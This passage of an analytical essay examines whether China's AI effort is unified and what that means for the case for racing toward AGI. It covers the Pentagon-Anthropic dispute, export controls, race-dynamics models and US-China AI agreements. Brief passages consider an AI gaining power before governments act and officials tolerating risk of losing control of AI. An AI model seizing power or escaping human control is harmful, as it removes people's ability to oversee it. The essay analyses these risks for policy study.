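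The first began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. Months of negotiation failed, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two different laws. Trump banned the government from using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

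Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them and blocked both bans, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. The Pentagon could therefore keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but for the time being it could not stop its contractors from dealing with the company.

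Meanwhile, other parts of the government were keen to use Anthropic's work. When the company unveiled Mythos in April, it let only a few organisations, including the government, test the model, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's article *License to model* (2026).

The second dispute was over who else could use it. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. By its explicit terms, the order was voluntary and did not create a licensing system. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. Mayer Brown reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a way round the safety restrictions. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, although Anthropic had shown the government Fable before releasing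 it.

The order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved organisations first.

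Just Security, a website on national security law, called the order's breadth unprecedented and contrasted the order with the administration's previously hands-off approach to AI. The order also conflicted with the Commerce Department's own published opinions, which said that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. The House had voted in January to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that power. In November the department returned to regulating chip shipments. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* points out that the new rule largely does not regulate the renting of computing power.

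A Chinese analyst could make the United States look unified by listing only accurate facts and leaving out the lawsuits and contradictions. The American government takes a quarter of the revenue from some chip sales. It asks to see new models before their public release, and in June it decided which foreigners could use them. It punished a laboratory that limited military uses of its models. The president got the head of the country's most important chip company his job back. Many American readers would take the same actions by Beijing as proof of a single national effort.

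But it would not be proof, for the same reason as in China. The American measures limit who can buy, use or sell a product, and no official has told Anthropic, OpenAI or Google which models to train or made them share their chips. The main difference is that an American company can sue and sometimes win, while DeepSeek could hardly expect to do the same against the Chinese military.

### Whether both sides make the same mistake

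Each side attributes its own inconsistency to disorganization but sees the other's as deliberate. American officials blame their chip reversals on lobbying and unfilled posts, while many of them read China's provincial plans and price cuts as strategy. Chinese commentators know that their own country has built wasteful data centres, but they see the H200 chip as a trap.

Jervis's main explanation for this is that outsiders cannot see how another government makes its decisions. That fits Chinese observers less well than American ones, because quarrels between American officials reach newspapers, court rulings and congressional hearings within weeks. In early December House committees questioned Huang for 11 hours, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump's China policy satisfies neither hawks nor doves* (2026). Chinese scholars who see one containment strategy mostly know about the disagreements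 but judge that they don't matter much.

They may be partly right. Officials who want to refuse China every advanced chip and officials who want Chinese companies to depend on American chips both want the United States to stay ahead. Phenomenal World describes the security officials and the technology executives as broadly agreed that technology is important in the rivalry with China, but divided over policy. The lopsided House vote on remote use also suggests a widely shared aim. So Chinese analysts have good reason to say that Washington wants to keep its lead, but much less reason to say that it has a plan for doing so.

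The American version of the mistake goes further, because people who say China is in a single race to AGI assume it has a shared aim as well as a shared plan. The evidence that Beijing has adopted that aim is mixed at best.

On narrower questions, though, suspicion can be right. Lin attributed chip smuggling to the commercial desperation of Chinese companies. But *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* cites a *New York Times* report that China's Ministry of State Security has formally made evading the American controls a national priority. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. If the report about the ministry is correct, American officials who suspected state involvement had a point, though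 the report doesn't show that the ministry organised most of this smuggling.

China encourages people to evade controls on American chips, while its customs officers turn away chips that Washington has approved. This looks as inconsistent as the US Commerce Department allowing sales to companies on the Pentagon's list. A single decision-maker could have reasons for both Chinese policies, since smuggling brings in the best chips and refusing the H200 protects Huawei. But two agencies doing different jobs would produce the same result.

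### What American disunity means for a rival

The disagreements in Washington have not visibly slowed the American AI labs. The disputes are mostly about what China can buy, and the companies keep training models whichever department is winning. The June order did interrupt the labs' work. Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for up to 18 days, and for two weeks its foreign employees needed permission to work with them. But the interruption came from the government's sudden use of its power, and a more united government could do the same.

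The reversals probably did more to help Chinese chipmakers. Wang and Delach think the sudden block on the H20 explains much of China's hesitation over the H200, and Sun expects uncertainty about American policy to strengthen Beijing's determination to rely on its own technology. Wang and Delach report that Beijing is subsidising its chipmakers by as much as $70 billion. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* found the American hope of keeping China dependent on American technology incompatible with China's drive to do without it. A steady embargo would have given Beijing the same reason to build its own chips, though steady sales might have weakened that reason. By switching between the two, Washington approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies while giving them reason not to depend on American supplies.

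American disunity doesn't make the United States much less threatening to China either. Anthropic's refusal to help with autonomous weapons would do little to reassure a Chinese general if the Pentagon could buy a similar model from a competitor. A divided government is also harder to trust. When Xi met Trump in November, he knew that the Commerce Department had tightened its rules three days earlier, and that a court, Congress or the next president could undo whatever they agreed. Even a Chinese official who followed every quarrel between the Commerce and State departments could sensibly prepare for a win by the side that wants to cut China off.

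## Whether the case for racing needs a unified rival

Someone convinced that nobody directs China's laboratories may still think the United States should hurry, because some arguments for racing depend much less than others on the rival being unified.

### "If we stop, someone there will get there"

The case for racing requires only one capable rival laboratory. If DeepSeek built AGI, it would hardly matter that Alibaba and ByteDance had been trying to put it out of business. Competition among Chinese laboratories may even strengthen the case, because more laboratories make more attempts.

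Having more laboratories also raises the chance that one of them makes a dangerous mistake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. A single national project that made the judgment once would have a 10 per cent chance of building it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns.

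The argument's weak point is its assumption that some Chinese laboratory "will get there". Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models, so they might progress more slowly if they had nobody to follow. They would also have to find enough chips for very large training runs without a government to pool them. A divided rival has more laboratories that could succeed, but each may have fewer resources.

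If a Chinese laboratory will build AGI whatever Americans do, stopping alone achieves little, but it doesn't follow that going faster helps. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) lists three things a government must assume before it drops safety rules to win a race: that a burst of speed will produce a lasting lead, that the rules slow companies down badly, and that being ahead without them will make the country safer. None of these assumptions is about whether the rival is unified.

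Abiri rejects all three assumptions and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The United States has kept only a short lead since then. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt. If that is right, the United States could keep its rules without losing much ground, even to a perfectly unified China.

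### "Their state will use it to dominate us"

In "The Free World Must Prevail," a section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world and completely control their own people. His argument requires a state, but that state need not have directed the research. It has to learn of the breakthrough in time, get hold of the model and the engineers who can run it, and use the model to gain power before anyone else catches up. China's intelligence law and its 2026 travel limits help with the first two steps, and few people expect DeepSeek to resist the party.

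If AI progress compounds as quickly as the same people usually expect, a government that learned of the breakthrough from a product launch might still act too late, because the head of the laboratory, or the AI itself, might already hold power. Loose control over laboratories would then endanger everyone, including the government. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could likewise empower a dictator at home.

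Analysts also disagree about how much power a lead would bring. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any advantage. The fear of domination depends much more on this dispute than on how China organises its research.

### "No agreement can hold"

This argument is stronger if the rival is divided. Suppose a treaty forbids a certain kind of training run, and each laboratory has a 95 per cent chance of obeying it for a year. A single national project would then have a 95 per cent chance of keeping the treaty, while the chance that ten laboratories acting independently would all keep it is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

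A government can raise the 95 per cent by inspecting its laboratories and punishing the ones that cheat. So people who deny that China is racing as one but want a treaty with it have to believe that Beijing can restrain companies it does not direct. Both beliefs can be true, because forbidding is easier than directing, but each needs its own evidence.

A unified rival can also break an agreement, as the Soviet Union did with its centrally run biological weapons programme. Breaches are more likely with a divided rival, but ten competing companies would probably find them harder to hide, since researchers change jobs and each company would have a reason to report a competitor that cheated.

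### A model with two teams, or five

Without an agreement, competitors may cut corners on safety to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows how the number of competitors affects this danger.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

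µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the bottom of the capability range to the top. At µ = 10, capability matters ten times as much as cutting corners.

The last part of the model is enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

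Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

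*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*, and otherwise 0

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/*k*, up to a maximum of 1, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. Then:

risk = 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if µ < *k*

risk = *k*^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) if µ ≥ *k*

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two teams matters. The leader can afford safety of Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. Then:

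risk = 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*

risk = 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*) if µ ≥ *e*

With enmity at its maximum (*e* = 1), the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Importance of capability | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
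| µ = 4 | 2 | 0 | 8% | 23% |
| µ = 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| µ = 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.3% | 10% |
| µ = 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and with five teams a weak one is unlikely to win.

Knowing more about capabilities also tends to raise the risk. This complicates a treaty, because inspectors checking whether laboratories comply would also learn how far each has got. But Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to agree.

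### What division does in the model

A unified China would be one team in this model and a divided China several. The field already has more than two teams, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another. A unified China would make four. If five Chinese laboratories replace it, there are eight, and at µ = 4 with every team's capability known, the risk rises from 39 to 59 per cent. So the model doesn't support treating Chinese disorder as a reason to relax. It doesn't support going faster either, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between nations.

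The rival's unity may also affect enmity. An American laboratory that expects the Communist Party to take any Chinese success will care more about losing than one that expects a Chinese company to sell cheap access to it. When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the risk depends on µ and on *e* multiplied by *n*, so halving the enmity exactly offsets doubling the number of teams. The other cases behave similarly. With µ = 1 and everyone's capability known, two teams at full enmity run a 67 per cent risk, as do five teams at half that enmity. A race narrative that exaggerates the rival's unity may therefore put the number of competitors too low and the enmity too high. Nobody has measured *e* or µ, so the model can't show which mistake is larger.

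The model does count against one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for racing. He argued that a healthy lead would give America "room to maneuver", since it could use part of the lead to make superintelligence safe. In the model, the average gap between the best team and the second-best is µ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the whole range of capability with two teams and a sixth with five. A divided rival therefore makes this plan harder, because the leader has, on average, a smaller lead to use for safety.

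The model gives every team the same chance of being the most capable, but Chinese laboratories are some months behind and short of chips, so each one probably adds less danger than the formulas imply. It also assumes that every team dislikes every other team equally, and it leaves out governments, which could seize an AI model or punish a careless company.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025, two months after his "AI War" advertisement, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI joined Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, in opposing a Manhattan Project for AGI like the one the USCC had recommended. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that such a project assumes rivals will accept "an enduring imbalance or omnicide" without trying to prevent it.

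Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one state tried to become the sole owner of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The rivals would begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case they would bomb data centres. Each state knows that the others can do this, so none should make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the relationship between the great powers.

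Nuclear deterrence depends on only a few decision-makers. Threatening to sabotage an AI project works as a deterrent only if someone on the threatened side can stop the project, and in China a company might be running it. Beijing can't call off a project it doesn't know about, and the laboratory might never hear of a threat made to Beijing. But sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, can hit the laboratory alone, so a founder who stood to lose a data centre worth billions might hold back without any order from the government.

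The state making the threat has a harder job, because it must distinguish a national bid for superintelligence from a company's next large training run. The tendency Jervis described would lead it to see a national bid too often. If American hackers wrecked a ByteDance data centre because they took ByteDance for an arm of the state, they would have attacked a firm that was competing with Alibaba, but the Chinese government would still have to treat it as an attack on China. China could make the same mistake by attacking an OpenAI training run that its analysts believed Washington had ordered.

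Division among a rival's laboratories also makes sabotage less effective. A single national project in one secure zone would be hard to reach, but destroying it would set the country back a long way. Sabotaging one Chinese laboratory would leave its competitors running, and they might welcome the damage.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether cyberattacks would stop a determined programme, and they find it hard to imagine a government bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country over activity that looked harmless. They add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi also thinks countries in that position might consider preventive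 action, including outright war. A wrong guess about whose project it was would do the most harm in such a crisis.

### The price of each mistake

A divided rival can still build AGI, and its government can still take control of it. Someone who misjudges how unified the rival is will therefore be wrong mainly about how fast it can move, whose decision led to a given event, and whether its leaders can keep a promise.

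An analyst who treats a divided rival as unified will add up all its chips as if one laboratory could use them, and expect it to move faster than it can. The analyst's own country is then likely to drop precautions to keep up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The analyst may also mistake a company's act for the state's, which could lead to sabotage of the wrong target, and may trust a leader's signature on a treaty that nobody has the means to enforce.

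An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and treat a unified rival as divided. The analyst then expects the rival's scattered chips to stay scattered, and is surprised if its government merges the laboratories. The analyst's own country may leave its models poorly guarded, or pass up a treaty that the rival could have enforced. American analysts knew that a single authority ran the Soviet atomic project and still expected the bomb years later than it came, so an analyst who also missed the central direction might do worse.

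A simple calculation shows how the two costs should affect a decision. Let *q* be the probability that the rival is unified, *U* the harm from being unprepared if it is, and *D* the harm from preparing for a unified rival that doesn't exist. Preparing is worth it when *qU* > (1 − *q*)*D*, which means when:

*q* > *D*/(*D* + *U*)

If being caught unprepared would be four times as bad as preparing needlessly, preparing makes sense when the probability of a unified Chinese effort is above 20 per cent. Someone who thinks such an effort unlikely could then still sensibly prepare for one. This is the reasoning behind Aschenbrenner's view that it would be reckless to count on the party's incompetence.

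But the threshold differs between measures. Guarding model weights against theft costs little and is useful against a unified rival, a single company or a criminal gang, so *D* is small and even a slight chance of a unified rival justifies it. Scrapping safety tests has a much higher *D*. It may also fail against a unified rival, because the danger of losing control of an AI remains even if the rival is real. That would lower *U*, which should count only the harm that preparing would have prevented. The threshold for dropping precautions might then be too high for even strong evidence of a Chinese national project to meet.

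RAND has proposed a strategy for this kind of uncertainty called "Freedom of Action", which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 473* (2026). It recommends spending money now to keep options open, for example on tools to measure AI progress at home and abroad and on technology to verify possible agreements. Most of this would be useful whether China has one AI programme or many.

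### What two presidents can promise

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The next exchange was due in November.

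The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differed more. Trump said the next day that the two "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted by jacquesthibs). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the official Chinese report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report contains no pledge about military decisions and no joint guardrails.

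Even Bessent gave two versions of the promise in one interview. The first covered "any military decisions", while the second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An army could keep the second, weaker promise while letting software choose individual targets. He also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

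In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that a leader negotiates such promises at two tables, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home who must accept the deal. A country can therefore break its word deliberately or through what Putnam called involuntary defection, when its leader meant to keep the promise but could not.

Involuntary defection is least likely in military command. The American and Chinese presidents both head their armed forces, and bargaining seems to play a smaller part in Chinese military affairs than in economic ones. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which leaders can also order. Deliberate cheating is the greater worry, since an outsider can't see whether a human approved a strike. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet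 "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launches, and doubt that every nuclear power would refuse to do it again.

Guardrails on laboratories would be harder to deliver. Chinese officials can withhold approval from a chatbot or a licence from an exporter, but neither power covers a model that a company uses only internally. Trump has less power over American companies. His June order on testing new models was voluntary, companies can sue, and Congress has not passed a federal law on frontier AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If the two leaders agreed on limits for laboratories, the American side might be more likely to fail to honour them.

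### Rules for captains

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt mainly with people their leaders could not supervise, the captains of their warships. In the 1960s the two countries' ships followed each other closely, and captains sometimes manoeuvred to intimidate. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the commander of the Soviet Navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

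The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In a 1985 article, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones found that serious incidents had become less common and called the agreement a "quiet success".

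The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement could not restrain a government that wanted a collision. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet waters. The agreement worked best against accidents and recklessness by individual captains, which an outsider might mistake for government policy.

The AI incident channel announced in September could do a similar job. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American network, Washington would need to learn quickly whether the Chinese government had ordered it, and Beijing might need to find out as well. The channel would have to reach an office that could get an answer from the company. In China that might be the internet regulator, the Commerce Ministry or the security services, and it is no clearer which office would answer in Washington.

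The naval model would fit limits on training much less well. A navy can punish its captains, and a captain gains nothing from a collision that both crews can see. But a laboratory is a private company, and it might gain a great deal by breaking a limit inside its own data centre, where nobody else is watching.

Some arrangements don't need one authority that can bind everybody. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, China did not join the governments' statement, but Zhipu signed the companies' safety commitments. A company's pledge binds only that company, and it may lapse when it becomes burdensome, but it doesn't depend on Beijing's authority over the rest of the industry.

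Siddiqui and colleagues also compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries. They found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk except privacy, including strong overlap on the need for AI systems to be transparent to their users. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked the most important American one, Biden's executive order on AI. The overlap is a starting point for talks, but a new president can undo it.

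Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. They argue that this research could succeed even if treaties failed, because it would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. A divided China would be little obstacle, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and the army could each use a published safety method without the others' consent. But each would have to choose to use it, and a laboratory in a hurry may not take the time.
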